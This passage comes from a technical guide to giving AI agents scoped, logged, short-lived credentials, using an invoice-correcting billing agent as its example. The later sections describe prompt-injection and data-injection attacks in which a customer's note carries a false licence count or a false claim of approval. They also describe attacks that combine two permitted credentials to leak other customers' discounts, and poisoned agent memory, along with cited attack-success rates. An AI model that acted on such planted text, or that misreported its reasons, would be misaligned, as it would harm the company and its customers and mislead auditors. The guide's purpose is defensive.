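However, offline narrowing leaves the issuer with no record of the new token. If the notice sub-agent starts behaving strangely, the broker has a record only of loan 731, and cancelling that loan would also cut off the billing agent, perhaps halfway through its correction. With token exchange, the issuer has a record of the sub-agent's token and can cancel it separately. Biscuit gives each added set of restrictions its own identifier, so a service can refuse one sub-agent's token, but only after someone finds the identifier and sends it to the service.

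With either method, a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires.

The billing company should use token exchange, because it has only one sub-agent and the ability to cancel that sub-agent's access separately is worth a short delay. Offline narrowing suits an agent that starts hundreds of helpers for a few seconds each, because their tokens would expire before anyone could decide to revoke them. A company can also combine the two, with an issuer creating the main agent's token and the agent's program narrowing it for short-lived helpers.

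### Recording who acts for whom

The tool server may also need a record that an accounts employee requested the work, that the billing agent accepted it and that a sub-agent is now making the call. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) defines a signed token that accompanies a request through a company's internal systems. The token lasts for minutes at most and records the user, the purpose and details such as an invoice number. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds fields for chains of agents.

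The billing agent's program would get a token from the company's transaction token service, and the sub-agent's program would exchange it for a replacement:

| Field | Billing agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| `sub`: the user | The accounts employee | Unchanged |
| `act`: the agent the user authorised | The billing agent | Unchanged |
| `originator`: the agent that began the chain | The billing agent | Unchanged |
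| `proximate_agent`: the agent that requested this token | The billing agent | The notice sub-agent |
| `hop_count`: the number of agents so far | 1 | 2 |
| `scope`: the permitted purpose | Correct the invoice and post a notice | Post a notice |
| `txn`: the transaction number | 731 | Unchanged |
| `tctx`: the transaction's details | Invoice 4417, from twelve licences to ten | Unchanged |
| `req_wl`: the programs that requested tokens | The billing agent | The billing agent, then the sub-agent |

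The `originator` and `act` fields differ when no user is involved, though they look redundant here. If the billing agent starts a month-end job on its own schedule, `sub` identifies the agent and `act` is absent, but `originator` still shows where the chain began.

With these fields, the tool server could refuse an invoice change from any agent after the first in the chain. An optional field records the chain's lowest trust level. If an outside assistant with a low trust level asks the highly trusted billing agent for a refund, the request keeps the low level. Otherwise the assistant could use the billing agent to get around its own access limits.

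If the notice sub-agent starts a translation agent, `proximate_agent` changes to the translator. The notice sub-agent's program remains in `req_wl`, but an investigator needs the issuer's log to reconstruct each step. An agent that passes on its old token without replacing it won't appear in the chain, so the hop count may be too low. Raut therefore requires agents to replace their tokens wherever a company uses these fields to make access decisions. Raut also requires the program around the model to request the tokens, and forbids offering token exchange to the model as a tool.

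Transaction tokens still need protection from theft because, as Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge, such a token "is not resistant to replay attacks". A service can record each transaction number and reject repeats, but this fails if several copies of the service don't share their records. It can also block legitimate work. If the billing agent reads the invoice and then updates it, both calls have the same transaction number, so a strict check would reject the update. A better defense is a proof, signed with the caller's private key, that covers both the request and the transaction token.

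These tokens are valid only inside the company. The chat proxy can check a token before it posts the notice, but it has to log in to the chat tool with that tool's own credential. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a way to describe delegation between organisations. The draft dates from March and was set to expire on 2 October.

None of these drafts is a finished standard. The basic transaction token is closest. The IETF's OAuth working group has reached consensus on version 11, dated 30 July, and planned to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December. The May version of Raut's agent extension was an individual proposal with no working group behind it, and Raut posted version 03 in October. The two drafts also seem to conflict, because Tulshibagwale and colleagues require each program to pass on the token unchanged, while Raut has each agent replace it.

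In September, the IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with the identities of programs, took over the broader draft by Kasselman and colleagues. At a meeting in June, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026), Yaron Sheffer supported the work but called it "more like shopping list of standards" and asked how its parts fit together. Another participant wanted it to cover chains of agents. The draft's July version explains how to preserve a user's identity and exchange tokens, but has no equivalent of Raut's agent fields.

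### Testing the pieces together

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, list eight requirements for an agent system that stays within its permissions even when an attacker controls everything the model outputs. They also compare existing standards with the list:

| Requirement | Billing example | Standards they credit with meeting it fully |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | The sub-agent's access leads back to the accounts employee | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
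| Narrowing at each step | The sub-agent can post but can't change the invoice | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Binding to the borrower | A copied token fails on another machine | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Short lifetimes | Access ends after ten minutes | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Automatic rotation | The agent's keys change without anyone's help | SPIFFE |
| Revocation that reaches every checkpoint | Cancelling the loan also stops the sub-agent | None |
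| Tamper-evident audit | Every action has a record that nobody can quietly alter | None |
| Decisions outside the model | The tool server refuses forbidden calls | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

The ratings are Dantuluri and Sundi's own reading of the standards, and some are debatable. SPIFFE, for example, binds a credential to its borrower only if the company avoids the bearer format. But no standard meets every requirement on the list, so a company has to combine several.

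Dantuluri and Sundi then examined four widely used agent frameworks. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, so developers have to add these controls themselves.

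MCP did somewhat better. Its rules of 28 July 2026 build on OAuth and require each token to name the server it is for, so a token stolen from the chat server won't work at the invoice server, though it may still work at the chat server. The rules don't require narrower access for each sub-agent or a record of the delegation. Actual servers can fall well short of the rules. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools with no authentication.

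The researchers also built a broker in about 160 lines of Python. It issues a narrower, short-lived token at each delegation, ties it to the receiving agent's identity and checks every tool call. They tested it in several ways:

- **Direct attacks:** The broker blocked all 11, which included removing a restriction, delegating someone else's token and using a token whose parent had been revoked.
- **Forgery:** It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens.
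- **Reach of a hijacked sub-agent:** In 2,000 random delegation scenarios, the sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions. With a shared bearer token, it could perform all 8,100.
- **Speed:** Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, and each token exchange about 5.4.

In a further test, the attacker presented a stolen token and the victim's identity credential, and the broker accepted them. Dantuluri and Sundi had expected this, because their design assumes that the identity system works. The protection is therefore no stronger than the checks that SPIFFE or a similar system performs before issuing an identity.

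Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a security product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. The environment was synthetic and had no live model. The difference between 1.5 and 8,100 follows largely from the setup, since the bearer token permitted everything and the broker's tokens permitted only the assigned task. The experiment does show that a sub-agent's access needn't grow with the company. But if the billing agent delegated access to every invoice, the same broker would let a hijacked sub-agent reach them all.

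The forgery result is reassuring about programming mistakes but provides little evidence about the cryptography, because random guesses almost never defeat a sound HMAC. The speed test ran on a laptop, and a separate broker would also need a network trip, which takes far longer than 2.6 microseconds.

### Replaying a token from another machine

To find out whether a service enforces the binding, the billing company's operator can try using the agent's token from a second machine. The test needs a harmless invoice and a token with several minutes left before it expires. The operator should first give the second machine a valid token of its own and confirm that the service accepts it. Otherwise, a firewall could be causing any refusal.

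| What the second machine sends | Expected result | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's token alone | Refusal | The service treats it as a bearer token |
| The agent's token with the second machine's own proof or certificate | Refusal | The service doesn't compare the key with the token |
| An exact copy of a DPoP request the agent has already sent | Refusal | The service doesn't remember used proofs, or its servers don't share the record |
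| The agent's token with a header naming the agent's certificate, sent around the proxy | Refusal | The service accepts that header from anyone |
| The agent's token and a copy of its private key, with a new proof or connection | Acceptance | The token has expired, or another check is blocking the request |

The operator should repeat the test against every server and by every network route, because a thief needs only one badly configured server. Afterwards, the original agent should use the token once more, to confirm that the refusals weren't caused by the token expiring. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the key leaked. If the key is supposed to stay in secure hardware, the operator should be unable to copy it for that row. The operator should then delete any copy of the key and replace the agent's identity.

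## Logging who borrowed access, for whom and what was done with it

Three weeks after the billing agent corrects invoice 4417, the customer complains that the invoice lists nine licences instead of ten. Somebody has to find out whether the agent made a mistake, a colleague changed the invoice later, or a thief used a copied credential. How much they can learn depends on what the company's systems recorded on the morning of the correction.

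### What an investigator needs to find out

| Question | If forty copies of the agent share one account | If each task has its own loan |
|---|---|---|
| Which copy of the agent acted? | Unknown, since all forty use the same name | The identity of that copy |
| Who gave the instruction? | Unknown | The accounts employee, with a task number |
| Who or what approved the access? | Nobody approved it for this task | The broker's policy or a named person |
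| What could the agent do? | Everything the account permits | Change the licence count on invoice 4417 |
| How long did it have access? | Since someone created the account | From 9:00:01 to 9:00:30 |
| What did it do? | The change, if the database logs changes | The same change, linked to this loan |

Logs from a shared account help show what was done with the access, but not who borrowed it or for whom. An agent that uses an employee's login is not much easier to trace. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* notes that a log may show that the employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee or an agent was using it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post from the US standards agency, warns that shared credentials are a particular problem in finance and healthcare, which need non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that whoever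 carried out a transaction can't credibly deny it. An employee who has lent a login to an agent can always claim that the agent carried out the transaction, and this may be true.

Rerunning an agent won't establish what it did with borrowed access. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a NIST workshop report published in November notes that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce.

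### One loan, entry by entry

Hartman's CB4A design includes a log format with twelve fields and six types of event. For the database half of the billing task, the log might look like this:

| Time | Event | Main contents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | `credential_request` | This copy of the billing agent asks to update an invoice; hash of its signed request form | Broker |
| 9:00:00 | `approval` | Approved; tier `auto`; approver `auto` | Broker |
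| 9:00:01 | `issuance` | Login `billing-731`; scope; time to live of 600 seconds | Broker |
| 9:00:20 | `usage` | Licence count on invoice 4417 changed from twelve to ten | Database |
| 9:00:30 | `revocation` | The agent has finished, and the database now refuses the login | Broker |

Every entry has the same `correlation_id`, 731, which links them. The request to post in the chat channel produces a second set of entries with the same number.

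The format has fields for the service and the action but none for the resource, so the invoice number appears only in the agent's request form. The log contains only a hash of that form, which can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't replace a lost one. The company therefore has to keep the forms too.

CB4A also has no event for an ordinary return. Its table uses `revocation` for this, so a finished task looks the same as an emergency stop unless the entry includes a reason. The table has no field for whether a call succeeded or which policy rule allowed the loan, although Hartman says elsewhere that the broker logs its reasoning.

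The log should also record which version of the agent was running. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends tying each agent's identity to facts that others can verify, such as a signature of its current code and model. If the billing agent starts making odd corrections on a Tuesday, the investigator can check the log to see whether its model changed on Monday.

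### Matching the broker's log to the service's

When a proxy makes the call, it can log the request and the reply. When the broker issues a temporary login or token instead, it can't record what happens afterward, so only the service can supply the `usage` entry. Hartman lists a direct call with a still-valid credential as a way to bypass the broker, although CB4A's recommended model uses such calls.

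Joining the two logs requires an identifier that appears in both. For a database, the broker can put the loan number in the temporary username, as in `billing-731`, and the database will record it with each logged statement. On AWS, the broker can put the number in the temporary session's name, which AWS includes in its activity log. If a service has no suitable field, the investigator has to match entries by account and time, which becomes guesswork when several agents work at once.

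The broker should choose the identifier. If the agent adds the loan number to each request itself, a hijacked agent can add someone else's.

Suppose the investigator collects these five lines from the morning of the correction:

| Line | Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00:01 | Broker | Issued `billing-731`, valid until 9:10 |
| 2 | 9:00:20 | Database | `billing-731` changed invoice 4417 from twelve licences to ten |
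| 3 | 9:00:30 | Broker | Ended loan 731 |
| 4 | 9:02:00 | Broker | Issued `billing-732`, valid until 9:12 |
| 5 | 9:14:10 | Database | `billing-old` changed invoice 4417 from ten licences to nine |

Lines 1 to 3 form a complete loan, and they show that the billing agent made the right correction.

Line 4 has no matching return, expiry or revocation. The agent may have crashed and the broker failed to end the loan, or the broker may have ended it without logging it. The operator can find out by trying the login. If the database still accepts `billing-732`, the loan has been open for three weeks.

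Line 5 explains the complaint. The broker never issued a login called `billing-old`, so the change came through a permanent account that somebody forgot to remove. The log doesn't show whether a thief, a colleague or an old script used it. The company should disable the account and look for every place that stores its password.

Software can make the same comparison every few minutes, so that nobody has to wait for a customer to complain:

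1. For each call in the service's log, look for a loan with the same number that was open at the time.
2. Check that the loan's scope covers the action and the resource.
3. For each loan whose time to live has passed, look for an entry that ends it.
4. Hold any mismatch for a few minutes before raising an alarm, because entries can arrive late and clocks can differ slightly.

Hartman recommends the first check in particular, with an alert for any use of a credential that doesn't match the broker's records.

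Comparing checkout records with the service's logs can cover only what the service logs. Many databases don't record reads unless an administrator turns that on, so a thief could copy the whole customer table without leaving a log entry to compare. The operator can test for this by reading a test invoice through a permanent test account and keeping a test credential checked out past its deadline. Both should trigger an alarm. A hijacked agent that misuses a credential it checked out will still pass every check, because its calls match a real checkout.

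### Making tampering detectable

Whoever used `billing-old` might want to remove line 5. An agent that can run commands could delete a log on its own machine, and an intruder in the broker could remove an incriminating approval. Hartman therefore keeps the log on a separate system in append-only storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't let either half of the broker change or delete existing ones. Some cloud storage can do this by locking each file until a set date.

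A hash chain provides a way to check that the storage has worked. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it:

H1 = hash("9:00:01 issued billing-731")

H2 = hash(H1 + "9:00:20 invoice 4417, twelve to ten")

H3 = hash(H2 + "9:00:30 ended loan 731")

An auditor repeats the calculation and compares the results with the stored hashes. If an intruder has changed "ten" to "nine" in the second entry, the auditor's H2 won't match the stored one. If the intruder has also replaced the stored H2, H3 won't match.

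The intruder can replace H3 too, because anyone can calculate a hash, so the company should regularly send the newest hash to another system the intruder can't reach. The table compares a chain on its own with one whose H3 is also stored elsewhere.

| What someone does | Can the auditor tell from the chain alone? | And with H3 stored elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the second entry but leaves the hashes | Yes | Yes |
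| Changes the second entry and recalculates H2 and H3 | No | Yes |
| Deletes the third entry and H3 | No | Yes |
| Leaves out the second entry from the start | No | No |
| Writes a false second entry from the start | No | No |

If the company sends a hash every minute, an intruder can still remove up to a minute's worth of the newest entries. Sending hashes more often shortens that gap.

An attacker who takes over the broker can issue a credential without logging it, and the hash chain will still be valid because it covers only the entries that were written. Hartman describes the remaining risk as an attacker taking over both the broker and the log, but taking over the broker is enough. The database's log would show the call made with that credential, provided the database sends its entries directly to the log system and not through the broker.

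CB4A reserves hash chaining for the most advanced of its three deployment levels, so a small company could follow the basic level and never add it. That seems too cautious for a feature that takes a few lines of code. An operator can test the chain by making two copies of the log, then changing an old entry in one and deleting the newest entry in the other. The checking program should reject both copies.

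### When the log stops working

CB4A requires the broker to refuse every checkout while the log is unavailable, because an attacker could otherwise disable the log and then borrow access without leaving a trace. The broker must also refuse checkouts if the decision point, the delivery point or the key store fails. If the service that contacts human approvers fails, however, automatic approvals continue.

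The rule makes every agent dependent on the log. At the company with 20,000 tasks a day, a ten-minute fault would block about 139 tasks, even if most were harmless chat notices. An attacker who can fill the log's disk can also stop all the agents.

Hartman expects this kind of pressure to tempt organisations into creating undocumented ways around the broker. CB4A instead offers an official emergency procedure, in which two people together authorise access without the policy check. This access ends after 30 minutes by default, and a review must follow. But the emergency procedure also has to write to the log, so it cannot be used when the log has failed.

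A second log in another location would prevent many of these outages. For low-risk loans, the broker could also keep entries on its own disk for a few minutes before sending them. An intruder in the broker could erase those entries, which is a tolerable risk for posting in the billing channel but not for issuing refunds. The broker should refuse loans for refunds and deletions as soon as both logs are unreachable.

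Open loans continue even when the broker refuses new ones. An agent that borrowed a ten-minute login just before the fault can keep using it, so the broker may need to end the riskiest loans early.

The broker should hand over a credential only after the log confirms that it has saved the issuance entry. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps could leave a loan unrecorded. An operator can test this by requesting a checkout with a test log disconnected, then again with the log reconnected but its disk full. The broker should refuse the checkout and raise an alarm both times. The second fault is harder to notice because the log server still responds but can't save anything.

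### Who is responsible for a loan

The approver in the billing example is `auto`, so no person looked at the request. Someone did write the policy that allowed it, though, and the log should include the policy's version so that an investigator can find out who. The company also needs to decide in advance who is responsible for what:

| Role | Person in the billing example | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
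| Requester | The accounts employee | Giving the right instruction |
| Owner | The head of billing | Deciding what the agent may do, and stopping it if necessary |
| Approver | The policy's author, or a finance manager for unusual requests | Deciding whether this access is reasonable |
| Reviewer | An internal auditor | Following up mismatches and reading a sample of ordinary loans |

Enterprise Security Tech's coverage of the six-agency guidance on agents quotes a comment that "every agent should have a human owner." But agents keep running when their owners change jobs, so the broker can check the staff directory before each loan and warn the reviewer if the agent's owner has left. The reviewer should not be the owner or the approver, who would be checking their own decisions.

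The log should record what the approver saw on screen and how long they took to answer, because a name alone doesn't prove that the person thought about the request. NIST warns that approving requests out of habit undermines the accountability that approval is supposed to provide. If a finance manager approved a large refund two seconds after the notification arrived, the reviewer has reason to ask about it.

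Investigators should treat the agent's stated reason for borrowing access as an unverified claim, since even an agent that nobody has hijacked can misdescribe what it did. The log should label the reason as the agent's own words and store it next to the employee's original instruction, which the company's systems should record before the agent receives it. If the employee asked the agent to correct a billing error but the agent wrote that the customer had cancelled two licences, the investigator should check what the agent read between receiving the instruction and writing its reason.

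Participants in the NIST workshop also wanted records of an agent's reasoning, because ordinary security monitoring can miss prompt injection. These records might help an investigator find the injected text, but a model's account of its own reasoning needs the same caution as any other explanation it gives.

### Keeping secrets and customer data out of the log

NIST includes logs among the places where organisations leave keys and tokens unprotected. A log entry can usually identify a credential by its loan number, without containing the credential itself. If an investigator might need to match a leaked token to a loan, the broker can also log the token's hash. This is safe for long random tokens but not for short passwords, because an attacker can hash likely passwords until one matches.

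Creating a temporary login can leak its password. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can copy the command that creates a user into its server log, including the password in plain text. The operator should create a test login and search the log for the password.

Append-only storage prevents deletion, so if the full text of every chat notice goes into the log, the company can't remove a customer's name when the law requires it. The log should contain only what an investigator needs, such as the invoice number, the field that changed and the old and new values. The agent's stated reason needs particular care because the model may copy a customer's details into it.

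If the text matters as evidence, the company can keep it in a separate store with a deletion date and put only a hash in the log. The company can then delete the text without breaking the hash chain. The hash should also cover a random value that the company stores and deletes with the text. Without that value, someone could guess a short message and confirm the guess by hashing it.

### What NIST asks and what EU law requires

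*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asks for advice on a planned NIST project. Two of its questions, on auditing and non-repudiation, are how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner" and how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation.

Hash chains make tampering detectable but don't prevent it, and the service's log can confirm an action. A log can preserve exactly what an agent wrote about its intent, but can't establish that the statement was true. To link each entry to a person, the accounts employee could sign the instruction and the broker could include the signature's hash in the entry. This would show only what the employee asked for, which may differ from what the agent did.

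NIST received more than 600 responses and in October published ten principles for agent identity systems. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, these include recording each agent's actions in a tamper-evident trail that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It plans to publish a practice guide with worked examples, but in November the NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page was still inviting comments. (The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now have to use for AI.)

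The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The Act doesn't require a hash chain or a record of each credential.

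For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and older guides may still give that date. An amending regulation postponed them in July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

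Annex III systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply to them are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amending text (Council of the EU, 2026) does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

An agent that only corrects invoices probably isn't high-risk, so the billing company would have no logging duty under these articles. An agent that decided which customers could buy on credit might be high-risk if those customers were individuals. Either way, ordinary accounting rules may require the company to keep a record of changes to its invoices, often for years.

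## Misuse of access that was properly granted

The billing agent can borrow the right credential, stay within its scope, return it on time and still do something the company never wanted. A few lines in a customer's note may trick it into putting a false number on the right invoice. Such an agent is a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its legitimate permissions. The term comes from a 1970s incident in which a compiler overwrote a company's billing records.

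### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare let it write to any file in that directory.

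Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system allowed it, and Tymshare lost the records.

Hardy couldn't find a sensible check to add to the compiler. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and some might have legitimate access to SYSX. A list of forbidden files would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive one. Tymshare tried a new command that let the compiler specify whether it was using its own permission or the customer's. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of permission, and not all permissions concerned files.

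Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, a mechanism from Dennis and Van Horn in which each capability names an object and grants permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler has a separate one for its statistics. A customer who can't write to the billing file can't give the compiler a capability for it, so knowing the file's name no longer helps.

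A checkout that covers only invoice 4417 protects the billing agent in much the same way.

### The right invoice and the wrong amount

Hardy's attacker chose the wrong file for the deputy to write to, but an attacker can also influence only what the deputy writes. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove that capabilities can't prevent every attack of this kind. In what they call a value attack, the deputy copies a value that the attacker controls into a protected location that the deputy already has permission to write to. The attacker never supplies a capability, so there is none for the system to reject.

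Suppose the accounts employee doesn't know how many licences the customer should have, and tells the billing agent to read the customer's note and correct invoice 4417. The contract is for ten licences, but in the note the customer asks for one and says the finance director has already approved the change. The agent changes the invoice from twelve licences to one.

| Control | What it prevents | Why the false correction still goes through |
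|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changes to other invoices, deletions and refunds | The agent may change the licence count on this invoice |
| Expiry | Changes after the ten minutes are up | The change takes less than a second |
| Binding to the borrower | Use of a stolen copy of the credential | The rightful borrower makes the call |
| Logging | Nothing at the time, though it helps someone find and reverse the change later | The entry shows a permitted change under a valid loan |

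Filters that look for instructions in the note may not help either. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that false data can mislead an agent, just as false instructions can. The note could contain a line that looks like a company record and lists the number of licences as 1.

False claims of approval are hard to filter too. For *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. In one email of each pair, the clause claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to act. Two prompt-injection filters did about as well as chance at telling the emails apart. Llama 3.3, an older open model, was told only to summarise the emails, but it replied to 54.0% of those with the claim and 49.8% of those without it. A version of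 the model trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can settle which claims of approval an agent should accept. An agent that rejects every claim will reject true ones, and an attacker can imitate any kind it accepts. But this argument holds only if the agent cannot check the claim, and the billing company can check by looking up the contract.

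### Does a broker block the confused deputy?

Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker blocked four threats, including the confused deputy, which they define this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." That definition fits the false correction exactly, but they don't describe the scenario they tested.

The call the broker blocked was almost certainly outside the access it had granted. In the tests, the broker decided whether an agent could use a particular tool on a particular resource. Changing invoice 4417 to ten licences and changing it to one involve the same tool and the same resource, so a broker that checks only those two things has to allow both or refuse both.

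| What the hijacked agent tries | Is it within the grant? | Would a broker like this stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change invoice 4418 | No | Yes |
| Delete invoice 4417 | No | Yes |
| Change invoice 4417 to one licence | Yes | No |
| Post the customer's payment details in the billing channel | Yes | No |

Stopping the first two calls is worthwhile, and the first is close to what happened at Tymshare. A broker could stop the third call if its tokens also restricted the amount. Dantuluri and Sundi's results support the claim that a hijacked agent stays within its permissions. They don't support the broader claim about authorised but unintended use.

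### When two harmless loans make a leak

Suppose the agent has to check the price on the invoice and explain the correction to the customer. It borrows read access to the company's price file, which includes every customer's discount, and then permission to email this customer. Each request looks reasonable, because the first credential can't send anything outside the company and the second can't read anything private. But if the customer asks in the note for other customers' discounts, the agent can look them up with the first credential and email them with the second.

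A broker that considers each request separately won't detect misuse that comes from combining permitted access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limits on combined access as one of the two main unresolved gaps, along with enforcement while the agent is running. It recommends tracking who passed permission to whom and where information came from. For example, the permission record can show that an agent is allowed to email a customer, while the information record shows that its draft email contains other customers' discounts.

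Models are also bad at keeping permissions separate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that when one message contained several requests, approval for one carried over to another in up to 65% of cases.

A rule against one agent borrowing both credentials wouldn't prevent this misuse, because two agents could split the work. One could read the price file and write a summary, and the other could email it. The restriction has to follow the information, so that a summary of confidential discounts is also marked confidential.

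The same difficulty arises over time if the agent keeps notes between tasks. It may return its access to the price file on Monday but still have the discounts in its notes on Thursday, when it borrows permission to send an email. Kim and colleagues warn that such memory can leak private data and that attackers can poison it. For example, a note that arrives on Monday might say that this customer's corrections never need checking. If the agent saves that as a fact, it could act on it on Thursday with newly borrowed, valid credentials. Thursday's log would contain no hostile text, because it arrived on Monday.

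The simplest remedy is to delete the agent's conversation and notes after each task, though the agent then has to look everything up again. A company that wants its agents to remember things can keep separate notes for each customer and record the source of each entry. The broker should check those sources before it lends permission to send anything outside.

### How often do agents misuse what they hold?

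*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents GrantBox, which connects agents to ten real tool servers with 122 tools for managing cloud systems, databases, email and files. The researchers generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious requests with plausible reasons. They planted five malicious requests, one at a time, in each ordinary task, giving 500 attacks for each combination of model and working method.

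The attacks succeeded 84.80% of the time. The rate was 90.55% when agents chose each step as they went, and 79.05% when they wrote a full plan first. Planning first seems to help an agent notice when it's being drawn away from its task, but not often enough. Zhang and colleagues tested no defences outside the model.

The four models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5. Attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, and never in 129 browser scenarios. These tests differ from GrantBox, so the drop from 84.80% to 2.0% doesn't measure progress.

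The risk of misuse depends heavily on the model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models. Flagship models attempted an unauthorised call in 18.9% of trials on average, while cheaper models, which a company might well choose for routine invoices, did so in 60.3%.

### What does a defence leave open?

A low attack rate may only mean that the model ignored the planted text. If a later attack gets the model to make a harmful call, the company depends on whatever checks are applied to that call before it reaches the service. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much those checks would let through.

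Ajar works on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection. It replays the correct steps of each task without running an agent. At each point, it checks whether the defence would allow various calls, some of which the task needs and many of which it doesn't, for a total of 10,471 checks. Each unneeded call has a weight of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on how far its effects reach and whether anyone could undo them. The leakage score is the share of that weight that the defence allows.

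Suppose Ajar offers three unneeded calls with weights of 1, 3 and 27. A defence scores 1 ÷ 31, or about 3%, if it allows only the first call, and 27 ÷ 31, or 87%, if it allows only the last.

In one task, which closely resembles the invoice correction, a landlord's notice raises the rent by 100, and the agent has to change a standing payment from 1,100 to 1,200. Ajar also includes a change to the same payment with the wrong amount. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making each defence's decisions.

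| Defence | How it decides | Rent of 1,200 (correct) | Rent of 0.01 (wrong) | Leakage over all tasks | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | Compares each call with the user's request | Allowed | Refused | 8.1% | 85.6% and 74.2% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each value came from | Refused | Refused | 9.0% | 86.6% and 64.9% |
| Progent | Writes rules for the task and updates them as results arrive | Allowed | Allowed | 10.3% | 87.6% and 87.6% |
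| AC4A | Writes rules once, at the start | Allowed | Allowed | 11.1% | 85.6% and 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | Blocks destructive or irreversible calls, and those aimed outside the user's declared environment | Allowed | Refused | 30.1% | 92.4% and 89.0% |

Progent didn't reduce task completion, but it would have let an attacker set the rent to almost zero. AC4A left about as much open to attack and reduced task completion by 35 percentage points. A list of permitted tools, with no limits on how the agent uses them, scored 35.5%. All five defences did better than that, though Auto mode did only slightly better.

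The first four leakage scores are too close to rank, and a defence often gives different answers when the same questions are repeated. AgentDojo's own checks confirmed only 27% of the labels that mark calls as needed or unneeded, and the rest depend on Ajar's rules. Ajar also can't show that a tighter defence stops more real attacks, because AgentDojo's standard attack no longer works on the undefended agent. Ajar is still the better guide for choosing a defence, because it doesn't depend on the model continuing to behave well.

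### Limits on amounts and recipients

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit. All three can limit which tools an agent sees, but by default none checks whether the account or amount in a call is authorised. A proposed add-on called ScopeGate makes this check using lists of approved recipients and limits on amounts, and refuses anything the rules don't mention. The operator writes the rules, and the model can't change them.

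ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could read ScopeGate's reasons for refusing. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the test, but ten is too few to establish how often it would refuse legitimate calls. An early version accepted "not a number" as an amount because its code only checked whether the amount was too large.

The best limit for the billing agent is the contract. The tool server can look up the number of licences itself and refuse any other value, so the customer's note can't affect the amount. If software can't read the contract, the server could allow a reduction of up to three licences and send anything larger to a person. The false note could then lower the count only to nine, and the company would lose one licence instead of nine. The limit should also apply to each customer's monthly total, or the attacker can take one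 licence at a time.

The notice's contents should be limited too. If the tool server uses a fixed sentence and fills in only the invoice number and the old and new counts, the agent has nowhere to put a customer's payment details.

### Rules on where data may flow

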